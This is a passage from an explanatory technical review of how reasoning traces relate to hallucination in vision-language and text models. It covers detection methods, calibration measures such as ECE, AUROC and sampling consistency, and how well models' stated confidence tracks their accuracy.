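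Even so, thinking can greatly improve accuracy. On the visual reasoning tasks of *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.3 with thinking off and 69.8 with thinking at its default setting.

### From the trace to the answer

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination separately in reasoning traces and answers, mainly for R1-Onevision-7B. The two rates were very closely correlated (above 0.96). While the model wrote its answer, the image received less than 4% of the combined attention to the image and the trace.

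The researchers then used GPT-5 and three human annotators to separate associative steps, like the guess about the fork, from ordinary ones. Associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate of ordinary steps. Some of that gap may come from the labelling, because an annotator who notices that an object is missing has a reason to call the step associative.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found that traces without hallucinated objects almost always led to answers without them, while traces with hallucinated objects usually led to hallucinated answers. Both studies used picture descriptions, where the trace can be close to a first draft of the answer, so strong agreement is not very surprising.

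The link between hallucinations in the trace and wrong answers looks weaker on other tasks. *MM-THEBench* (2026) reports hallucination rates below 15% in traces that end in right answers and above 30% in those that end in wrong ones. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that some traces misdescribe the picture and still reach the right answer, and that some accurate traces reach a wrong one.

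A common way to reduce hallucination is direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. Each response normally includes both a reasoning trace and an answer. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training on pairs that had the same trace and differed only in the answer. The two versions hallucinated at similar rates, so the usual method may teach the model little about its reasoning.

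After the usual training, reasoning traces still contained more hallucination than answers. The rate for whole responses stayed close to the rate for traces, partly because a response counts as hallucinated if either its trace or its answer contains a hallucination. A user who read only the answers would see fewer errors than one who also read the traces.

### Cause or shared difficulty

None of these correlations shows that the error in the trace caused the error in the answer. A dark or cluttered picture could cause both. *CausalSpatial* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Accuracy did not consistently improve when models answered before reasoning, which suggests that the errors came from poor perception and the trace merely expressed them.

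Testing for causation requires changing the text while keeping the picture the same. *HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with captions. A model wrote several captions for each input, and a set of detectors voted on whether each was faithful or hallucinated. A model then answered a yes-or-no question about the picture, given either a faithful or a hallucinated caption. The table shows accuracy with the hallucinated caption minus accuracy with the faithful one, in percentage points.

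| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Robot grasping | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Skin lesions | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Tomato diseases | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

The text therefore affects the answer, but in this study false text mostly helped. In one case, a faithful caption described a skin lesion's irregular border, and the model wrongly called the lesion malignant. The hallucinated caption added signs of blood vessels that the picture did not support, and the model correctly called the lesion benign. "Hallucinated" here includes anything the detectors could not verify, so some of these captions may contain a good guess about the diagnosis.

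On text-only tasks the effect was inconsistent, ranging from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 13.8.

The large gains also depend on the temperature at which the captions were sampled, a setting that controls randomness. They appeared at 0.6, but at 0.3 GPT-4o's gain of 11.8 points on skin lesions became a loss of 5.1, and its gain of 14.7 on tomato diseases became a loss of 4.5. In another test, He and colleagues took cases that the model solved only with the hallucinated caption and masked the key false words, which cut accuracy on skin lesions from nearly 100% to 38%. The result is suggestive, but some of the fall would be expected on any second attempt because they had selected only successes.

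*HIVE* does not settle the question about traces, because its main experiment changes a caption in the input. It also has the model answer yes or no before writing its reasoning, so the written steps cannot affect the answer.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one sentence at the start of the reasoning traces of ten open-weight models. They tested each model only on questions it answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true one. The table gives average accuracy. The last column gives results when text containing the same evidence replaced the picture, and covers only questions that a model could solve in both forms.

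| Questions | Neutral sentence | False sentence | False sentence, evidence as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 94.3% | 49.8% | 86% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 79% |
| Mathematics shown as an image | 93.6% | 77.6% | 87% |

In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly said that a cap in a picture was black. Given the same picture and a false sentence calling the cap red, it answered red. When it got the evidence as text, it answered black despite the false sentence.

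Shared difficulty can't explain this result. Even on everyday scenes where a model assigned its unaided answer a probability above 99%, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time. Recovery ranged from 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B to 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

The experiment also counts against attention drift as a full explanation. The false sentence came first, before a long trace could have drawn attention away from the picture. Models that adopted the false claim still attended to the object it described but almost never questioned the claim.

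Earlier experiments with text showed that a planted sentence may differ from a model's own mistake. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used traces that the models had written themselves. Each of 16 models reasoned about one picture and then received a similar picture with a different right answer, while the old trace stayed in its input. Deleting the observations and deductions from the old trace raised the share of correct new answers by 44 points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the old final answer barely changed the models' preferences. The models were evidently reusing their earlier description of the evidence, not just repeating a conclusion.

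These two studies are good evidence that text in a trace can cause a wrong answer. They can't show how much of the 0.96 correlation is due to this effect, because one used planted errors and the other used traces that matched the original picture. A closer test would be to correct naturally occurring false statements in traces about pictures, as Lu and colleagues did with text.

### How much the remedies help

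Researchers have tried to restore models' attention to the picture, change how they select words, and improve their traces through training. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) showed models the image again at regular intervals. Ma and colleagues lowered the probability of words whose support was scattered across the picture, but only during associative steps. Fang and colleagues trained models on shortened traces and then on corrected ones. Kong and colleagues trained models to assign a higher probability to a right answer after a good trace than after a damaged one. Fan and colleagues blocked the model's access to the old trace while it worked on the new picture.

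| Remedy | Measure | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the image again | Accuracy | about +1.5% overall | |
| Changing word probabilities | CHAIR_S | 22.0 → 15.4 | 23.8 → 16.0 |
| Shortened and corrected traces | CHAIR_S | 36.7 → 35.0 | 40.7 → 35.3 |
| Traces that support the answer | CHAIR_S | 31.7 → 24.3 | 36.7 → 21.7 |
| Blocking the old trace | Answers that match the new picture | 35.3% → 53.6% on average | |

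The CHAIR_S results can't be used to rank the methods. Before any extra training, MM-Eureka scores 44.0 in Fang and colleagues' study and 34.0 in Kong and colleagues', although both used 300 pictures from the same collection. That 10-point gap is larger than any improvement in Fang and colleagues' study, where the smallest gain amounts to five descriptions out of 300.

Targeting the right steps seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues changed word probabilities only in the associative steps of PixelReasoner-7B's thinking, accuracy on MathVista rose from 62.6% to 64.0%. Changing them throughout the thinking reduced hallucination almost as much, but lowered accuracy to 61.4%.

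Blocking the old trace reduced the share of answers that matched the old picture from 39.2% to 3.7%. Correct answers replaced only about half of the eliminated answers, and answers that matched neither picture replaced the rest.

Telling a model to look again is less effective. A prompt-only version of the blocking method gave no reliable gain. Lyu and colleagues found that prompts to check the picture made models reject true statements too, and that steering attention during generation failed. Fine-tuning on examples of recovery did work, including when the false claim was worded in a way the models had not seen in training. When pictures lacked crucial information, the models in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reflected more but seldom abstained. Uncertainty in the trace may still help flag errors, since *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that it predicts hallucination about images better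 than uncertainty in the answer does.

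## Confidence read from probabilities, repeated samples and internal states

The easiest confidence score to obtain is the answer's token probability, which comes from the same run as the answer. It is often informative when a model answers directly, but it is less reliable after a long trace, because by then the trace has usually determined the answer. Other scores require the extra work of running the model several times, reading its activations or analysing the text of the trace.

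### What a single run leaves out

A reasoning model given a question q first writes a trace r and then an answer a. The probability that it gives answer a, counting every trace it might have written, is

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Here P(r | q) is the chance that the model writes that trace, and P(a | q, r) is the chance that it then gives answer a. A single run contains one trace, so the token probability of its answer is P(a | q, r) for that trace, not P(a | q).

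Suppose that traces on some question lead to answer A with probability 0.5, to B with 0.3 and to C with 0.2. Whichever answer the trace reaches, the model then writes it with probability 0.98 and splits the remaining 0.02 between the other two. This gives

P(A | q) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.495

But almost every run has a confidence of 0.98, whether it ended at A, B or C. If A is right, only about half of the runs are correct. Over many such runs, ECE would be almost 0.5 because confidence is that far above accuracy, and AUROC would also be about 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same score.

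The 0.98 correctly measures only how likely the model is to write B after a trace that argues for B. The model's uncertainty about the original question lies in the many small choices of wording and approach that make up the trace. A model that answers directly makes no such choices beforehand, so its uncertainty has to show in the probabilities of the answer tokens.

Repeated runs reveal the missing uncertainty. Ten runs should produce about five As, three Bs and two Cs, which puts sampling consistency near 0.5. The estimate is rough, since the standard error for a true share of 0.5 is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. It requires comparing the answers, because averaging the ten token probabilities would give 0.98 again.

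Repeated sampling estimates how often the model gives an answer, which can differ greatly from how often the answer is right. DeepSeek-R1 misidentified RFC 3866 as a document about email headers. If every trace started from this error and 95% of them reached the same wrong answer, sampling consistency would be about 0.95, and more runs would only make that estimate more precise.

### Detection after step-by-step prompting

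In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions that the model answered either at once or after writing up to 512 tokens of reasoning. They calculated entropy from the probability of each option. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one option and grows as the probability spreads out. The table compares direct answers with answers after a plain "step by step" prompt.

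| Model and questions | Accuracy | Fall in entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 67.4% → 87.9% | 93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 93% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 87% | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 49% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
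| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 54% | 0.80 → 0.76 |

The models became more accurate and much more confident, but their confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Two other prompts had similar effects. One asked which subproblems to solve first, and the other asked for as many basic operations as possible in each step. Across all three prompts, AUROC fell in all 18 comparisons and entropy fell in 17. With reasoning, the distilled DeepSeek model had lower entropy than Llama on every question set, although it made more mistakes.

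Some of these figures may be unreliable. To get direct answers from the DeepSeek model, the researchers gave it an empty thinking block, which it was not trained to work from. Llama's 91.6% on MMLU is also surprisingly high for an 8-billion-parameter model, so something about the scoring may be unusual.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight methods of detecting hallucinations on three sets of factual questions and one news-summarisation task. They used four models, the three prompts and two ways of marking responses (matching text and comparing meaning). AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 resulting settings.

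| Detector | What it uses | Settings in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Attention within one response | 41 of 96 |
| EigenScore | Spread of activations across 15 responses | 48 of 96 |
| Hidden score | Activations in one response | 53 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Contradictions with 20 other responses | 56 of 96 |
| Perplexity | Average token probability | 64 of 96 |
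| Sharpness | Token probabilities adjusted using activations | 68 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question version | The model's view of whether other responses support this one | 68 of 96 |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is | 42 of 54 |

The paper gives stated-confidence results for only 54 settings, so declines make up 57% of the planned settings or 61% of the 726 reported, a modest majority either way. The count also ignores the size of each decline. For the distilled DeepSeek model, one version of SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.646 to 0.645 on one question set, while the other version fell from 0.71 to 0.54 on a different one.

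The measured effect of reasoning on AUROC depends heavily on how responses are marked. With stated confidence excluded, reasoning lowered AUROC in 66% of settings when the researchers matched text, but in only 53% when they compared meanings. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model and questions. On TriviaQA, reasoning lowered the AUROC of perplexity for the distilled DeepSeek model from 0.54 to 0.51 under text matching, but raised it from 0.52 to 0.66 under meaning comparison.

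Cheng and colleagues' results partly support their conclusion that consistency-based methods are the most robust. EigenScore, which compares the activations of several responses, declined in half of its settings, and the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT declined in more than half. The attention score, which uses only one response, declined less often than either.

One of their examples shows how disagreement between repeated responses can signal an error in a confidently worded answer. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer and attributed it to reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 without reasoning to 1.0 with it. The right answer, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of 15 repeated responses with one method and 1 of 20 with the other.

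In the paper's results, advanced detectors don't consistently beat perplexity even without reasoning, although the paper says they normally do and lose this advantage once the model reasons. When TriviaQA answers were marked by meaning, perplexity had the highest AUROC of all eight detectors for Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, at 0.79.

The largest model in the study has 70 billion parameters, and the only reasoning model is the distilled 8B one. Current reasoning models differ greatly in size and training, so the 57% figure is a poor estimate of how often detection would get worse for them.

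### How AUROC can fall without hiding any error

Reasoning may lower AUROC by correcting the errors that were easy to detect and leaving the hard ones, even if it doesn't make any error harder to detect. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Answers | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.4 | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
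| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Without reasoning, half of the wrong answers rank below every right answer and the other half tie with the right answers, so AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Reasoning corrects 15 of the easily detected errors. Only a fifth of the remaining errors then rank below the right answers and the rest tie, so AUROC falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

Each remaining error has the same confidence as before. Reasoning also leaves the user better off, because someone who discards every answer with confidence below 0.5 would keep 75 right answers instead of 60, and would still keep 20 wrong ones.

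This could explain part of what Cheng and colleagues found, since accuracy rose by 5 to 23 points in the multiple-choice comparisons above. A better test would keep the answers fixed and change only the reasoning before them.

### Holding the answer fixed

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) ran such a test on vision-language models. They first compared confidence scores with and without reasoning for four models on four sets of questions about pictures. The token-probability score is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, excluding those in the trace. Sampling consistency is based on ten runs.

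Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, reasoning made token probability less well calibrated in 13 and sampling consistency better calibrated in all 16. The average ECE of token probability rose from 0.245 to 0.322, while that of sampling consistency fell from 0.337 to 0.236. Sampling consistency with reasoning was therefore only about as well calibrated as token probability without it, and some of the 16 improvements were tiny, such as from 0.310 to 0.304.

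These results may not hold for every kind of training. Yao and colleagues also measured confidence by agreement among ten runs, and found that three of the four text models they compared with ordinary counterparts were less well calibrated.

The sampling method also affects consistency. For two of the models, Welch and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a combined probability of 80%. If a model answers directly and gives one token a probability of 85%, it will choose that token every time, for a consistency of 1.0. This may be one reason consistency was so overconfident without reasoning.

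Welch and colleagues care most about how well confidence ranks answers, which they measure with the prediction rejection ratio. If a user discards the least confident answers first, the error rate among the rest should fall. The ratio is 1 if the error rate falls as fast as possible, 0 if the ranking is no better than random, and negative if it is worse than random. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answering directly, the same model prompted to reason in steps, and a version trained to reason.

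| Questions and score | Direct | Prompted for steps | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds, token probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Pet breeds, consistency | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge, token probability | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| General knowledge, consistency | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| University-level exams, token probability | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| University-level exams, consistency | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
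| Mathematics (MathVista), token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics (MathVista), consistency | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

On mathematics, the version trained to reason answered 80% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for the direct version, but its token probabilities were almost useless for finding its errors. Consistency ranked its answers much better.

The pet breeds are an exception to the paper's description of consistency as reliable across all the question sets. By this measure, prompting for steps made consistency worse at ranking these answers for all four models. The task is to recognise a breed from a photo, and reasoning didn't make this Qwen model more accurate. When a model misperceives the photo, its traces may well repeat the mistake.

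Token probability also became a worse measure of confidence where accuracy had not improved. Prompting the Qwen model to reason in steps lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 76.2% on pet breeds and from 55.9% to 52.1% on general knowledge. These drops are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning merely removed the easy errors. But reasoning could still have corrected some errors while creating others, so accuracy alone doesn't rule that idea out.

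Following individual questions gives stronger evidence. Welch and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model was right before and after it reasoned. Token probabilities tended to rise with reasoning in every group, including the questions the model got wrong both times. In one example, the correct answer to a measurement question was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. Its confidence in 3 rose as the trace converged on that answer, and ended higher than it was without reasoning.

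The key experiment kept the answer and its correctness fixed. The researchers took general-knowledge traces that mentioned the model's final answer, replaced each mention with a placeholder, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. They repeated the test on MathVista.

| Rejection ratio for token probability | General knowledge | MathVista |
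|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Mentions of the answer hidden | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Random tokens hidden | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 0.50 | 0.52 |

For general knowledge questions, hiding the answer in the trace restored nearly all of the lost ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The model had given high probability to both right and wrong answers largely because they already appeared in its trace. The answers were the same before and after hiding, so a change in the mix of errors can't explain the improvement.

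The evidence is much weaker for mathematics, where hiding the answer recovered only a fifth of the loss. Welch and colleagues explain the remaining loss by suggesting that the trace may still imply the answer. For example, 12 is easy to guess from "7 + 5 =" even when every 12 is hidden. Some of the loss could also have another cause.

The inflated confidence depends more on whether the text already states an answer than on the length of the trace. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since longer traces went with lower confidence. In a small test on 200 MathVista questions, the researchers asked a model to reason and answer again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in its context. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1.

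Sampling ten answers is worth the extra computation only if the answers are compared. Welch and colleagues also averaged the log-probabilities of the ten answers without checking whether the answers agreed. On MathVista, the rejection ratio of this score fell from 0.44 for direct answers to 0.04 for the version trained to reason, as the example with A, B and C would suggest. The extra computation is considerable, because the version trained to reason wrote about 1,400 tokens per MathVista question. Ten runs therefore take around 14,000 tokens to score an answer that is usually one or two tokens long.

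### Checking the claims inside a trace

Errors in the trace may not show in the answer, so some detectors check the trace as well. Lu and colleagues tested seven detectors on their questions about internet standards, and none of the seven consults the standards themselves.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of repeated answers about each claim | 0.85 | 79% | Days |
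| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions with other responses | 0.71 | 55% | Hours |
| Logit entropy | Spread of token probabilities | 0.53 | 53% | Minutes |
| Spectral entropy | Structure of the activations | 0.50 | 62% | Minutes |
| Attention strength | How much tokens attend to themselves | 0.46 | 54% | Minutes |
| HDM2 | A model trained to detect hallucinations | 0.45 | 37% | Minutes |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Token probabilities, focusing on alternatives that would change a claim's meaning | 0.41 | 43% | Hours |

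Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning, so two answers count as the same if they differ only in wording. Lu and colleagues applied it.

1. A language model splits the text into single claims, such as "RFC 3866 is about email headers".
2. It writes several questions about each claim, such as what RFC 3866 is about.
3. The model under test answers each question several times.
4. Another model groups answers that imply each other. "Email headers" and "the headers of emails" would go in one group, and "language tags" in another.
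5. The program adds up the probability in each group and calculates the entropy, H = −Σ_g p(g) × ln p(g), where p(g) is the share of group g.
6. It averages the entropy over the questions about a claim. A high value suggests that the model is making the claim up.

If all the answers fall in one group, H is 0. If they split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 across three groups, H is about 1.03. The method is slow because it asks so many questions. Scoring a text of 1,014 tokens could take two hours, and many reasoning traces are longer.

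The good result for semantic entropy may come from a test on only 19 responses. Its accuracy of 78.95%, recall (the share of hallucinated responses it flagged) of 81.82% and AUROC of 0.8523 are exactly the scores it would get by flagging 9 of 11 hallucinated responses, passing 6 of the other 8, and ranking 75 of the 88 possible pairs correctly. The paper reports margins of less than one percentage point for these scores. If the test really was that small, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to nearly 1, and semantic entropy might be no better than SelfCheckGPT.

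The high recall of some other detectors is also misleading. Spectral entropy flagged 92% of the hallucinated responses, but with an AUROC of 0.50 it must have flagged correct responses about as often. The paper's introduction understates SelfCheckGPT's score by saying that the alternatives to the best method scored below 55%.

The test may have been unfair to several detectors. DeepSeek-R1 generated the responses in the dataset, but the researchers ran the detection tests on a distilled model with 14 billion parameters. Detectors that read activations or token probabilities may therefore have measured how a smaller model processes another model's text, which could explain why most of them did no better than chance.

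The choice of lookup questions put detectors that compare repeated answers at a different disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1 had consistently got all of these questions wrong, so the set favored false beliefs that recur across samples, which comparing answers can't reveal. The sampling-based methods reached only 43% accuracy on this group. Some hallucinated traces even had lower semantic entropy than correct ones, because the model kept repeating the same false claim.

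One smaller analysis is consistent with the idea that uncertainty is higher early in the trace. Claim-conditioned probability, where higher values mean more uncertainty, averaged 0.297 in the first third of the generated text and 0.268 in the rest. It was higher in the first third for all four groups of questions, including those the model answered correctly.

### When the answers agree but the reasons do not

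A model can also give the same answer in repeated runs for incompatible reasons. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a HotpotQA question about where a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters answered "New York" in three of four runs. It based that answer on the bank Smith Barney in one run, on Procter & Gamble and a company called "Smith & Nance" in another, and on the advertising agency Ogilvy in a third. In the fourth run, it invented an insurance company in Washington.

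The answers have a consistency of 0.75, which makes the model look fairly confident, but its traces show that it has not identified the company in the question. Different made-up accounts of the company lead to the same city because New York is a good guess for the headquarters of a large company.

Wang and colleagues built a detector called RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation) to catch such cases. It needs the text of one main response, generated by always choosing the most likely token, and several randomly sampled responses. It doesn't need the tested model's activations or probabilities, so it can be used with commercial models that show their traces.

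A small language model first condenses each trace to the steps that support its answer. To create its training data, the researchers had a stronger model write several summaries of each example trace. They discarded summaries that didn't lead to the right answer, chose the shortest of the rest, and used that summary only if another model judged that the original trace supported it.

RACE then adds up four scores, each of which is higher when hallucination seems more likely:

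- *Contradictions between traces.* A separate model estimates how likely each step of the main trace is to contradict the other traces. Steps that matter more to the answer count for more.
- *Disagreement between answers.* This is a variant of semantic entropy that also considers how similar the answers within each group are.
- *Poor fit between trace and answers.* This score measures how uncertain a model is about the sampled answers after reading the main trace.
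- *Speculation.* This is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that the condensed version leaves out.

In the Robert Smith example, the answers would disagree moderately, while the contradictions between the traces should raise the total score. Wang and colleagues report that RACE did better overall than existing detectors on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and two other sets of factual questions, and that each of its four parts helped.

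The sum weights the four scores equally, although their ranges differ. The contradiction and speculation scores can't exceed 1, whereas the entropy of four different answers is about 1.39, so disagreement between answers can dominate the total. The speculation score also penalises a trace that considers several companies and correctly rules them out, as careful reasoning often does.

The fit between trace and answers also needs careful interpretation, because Welch and colleagues showed that a trace makes its own answer predictable whether or not that answer is right. RACE partly avoids this problem by testing the main trace against answers from other runs. But if every trace contains the same factual error, the traces won't contradict each other, the answers will agree, and the main trace will fit them all, so RACE would give a confident wrong answer a low hallucination score.

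### Reading activations as the trace unfolds

A classifier trained on labelled errors might catch false claims that appear in every run, provided the model's activations differ when it fabricates something. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests this approach on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method treats each sentence of a trace as a step and scores it as the model writes, without further runs.

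For each step, the method averages the model's activations at one layer over the step's tokens. Later tokens get more weight, up to about 2.7 times the first token's, because they reflect more of what the step contains. A small classifier uses this average to estimate the probability that the step introduces something false or unsupported.

A trace can recover from a bad step, so a second classifier estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong as a whole. It uses the same activations together with the first classifier's score. Let s be the score for the current step and p the score for the trace so far. If s is higher than p, training adds a penalty of

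(s − p)² × s²

With s = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the penalty is 0.6² × 0.9², or about 0.29. With s = 0.4 and p = 0.3, it is only 0.0016, so the second classifier learns to respond to high values of s and largely ignore low ones. The penalty does not apply when p is above s, so the score for the trace can stay high after one good step. Training also gives extra weight to the final step, where the score is used to judge the whole response.

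| Model | AUROC for steps | AUROC for whole responses | Accuracy for whole responses | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 87.5% | 51.7% |

The last column comes from the share of hallucinated answers in the full dataset. For Llama that share was 73.5%, so if the test questions had the same mix, a program that flagged every response would do nearly as well as the 78% highlighted in the paper's introduction. The method clearly helps for the distilled DeepSeek model, but a simpler classifier that averages the activations over the whole trace did almost as well there (0.91, against 0.92 for the full method). The introduction also claims more than 87% accuracy at both levels, but for Llama that figure matches the AUROC, and the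 accuracy was about 80%.

The method misses more faulty steps early in a trace, where a warning would be most useful. At the standard threshold, it caught only about a third of the faulty steps in the first third of Llama's traces, compared with more than 80% in the last third. AUROC, however, fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last. The early scores therefore rank steps well but are often too low to reach the threshold, so lowering it for early steps might help.

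In the paper's example traces, the overall score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correct steps. The slow fall is useful if the correction later turns out to be superficial, but it also means that a program that stops the model at the first high score would sometimes interrupt a successful repair.

The task probably looks easier than it is, because the labels took the final answer into account and the dataset excludes seemingly paradoxical traces. A classifier trained on such data may perform poorly when faulty reasoning suddenly reaches a right answer. The method also needs access to activations, which developers of closed models generally don't give to outside users. Those users have to rely on repeated runs, the visible text and whatever probabilities the developer provides.

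## Confidence that models state about their own answers

Users can also ask a model how sure it is, which takes one run and no access to the model's internals. But the model generates its stated confidence as text, so a reply of "90%" can depend on the reasoning that led to the answer.

### Asking for a number

Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had each model work on the question, assess its own confidence, and then pick one of ten bands from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a number between 0 and 1 and, on multiple-choice questions, for the probability of every option. Others use a scale from 1 to 5, or ask in a separate message after the model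 answers.

Models tend to use only a few of the available confidence values. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence bands. Having so many tied answers limits AUROC, no matter how well the bands match accuracy.

A long trace could make a model's stated confidence more accurate. If the model tries a second answer and rejects it, or writes that it is unsure of a date, the trace contains evidence of how hard the question was. A long trace could also make the stated confidence less accurate, because a trace that supports one answer throughout looks convincing even if the answer is wrong. Welch and colleagues found a similar effect in token probabilities, which rose once the model had stated the answer in the trace.

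### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, to their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of trivia questions and four sets of difficult exam questions. The reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

The tables behind that count appear to contain a copying error: the results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to the third decimal on all six question sets. Leaving out either model still gives 27 of 30, so the overall finding holds.

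Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better confidence estimates. On the trivia set NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and the ordinary GLM-4 got 64%, but GLM-Z1 still had the better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

The two GLM models also differ in training, so the researchers ran a cleaner test in which they kept each model the same and changed how it reasoned. They showed three ordinary models a few traces from a distilled DeepSeek model and had them reason in the same style. ECE and AUROC improved for all three models on both trivia sets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rising from 0.63 to 0.80. The other two models' ECE fell by only 0.02 to 0.05.

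Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by removing one component at a time from traces of the distilled 32B DeepSeek model, then asking for the answer and confidence again. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite traces when deleting text was not enough.

| Removed from the trace | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
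| Nothing | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 | 0.195 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 | 0.187 | 0.72 |
| Words of doubt ("maybe", "I think") | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.262 | 0.78 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| The whole trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 | 0.359 | 0.62 |

When the alternative answers are removed from the reasoning trace, only the argument for the final answer remains. Accuracy hardly changes, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is about as bad as with no trace. This is good evidence that one-sided reasoning inflates confidence and that considering other answers counteracts it. Asking the model to reflect on its own confidence makes little difference by comparison.

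Removing the words of doubt made ECE worse but improved AUROC. The model became more overconfident, but on TriviaQA it now stated either 95% or 65% almost every time. The answers at 65% were mostly wrong, so errors were easier to pick out.

The test covers one model, and that model would not have written the edited traces itself. The researchers checked 100 examples and found that more than 90% of the edits worked as intended. They also report that adding "Wait" to make the model think longer did not reliably improve calibration, so the content of the trace seems to matter more than its length.

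### A comparison that does not isolate reasoning

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six question sets, using a preregistered analysis plan. They report average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. Weighting their results for each task by the number of questions gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

The gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy depends heavily on difficulty. On reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, the models averaged 94% accuracy and 82% confidence. On logic questions from the law school admissions test, they averaged 59% accuracy and 84% confidence. Psychologists call this pattern of underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones the hard-easy effect, and people show it too.

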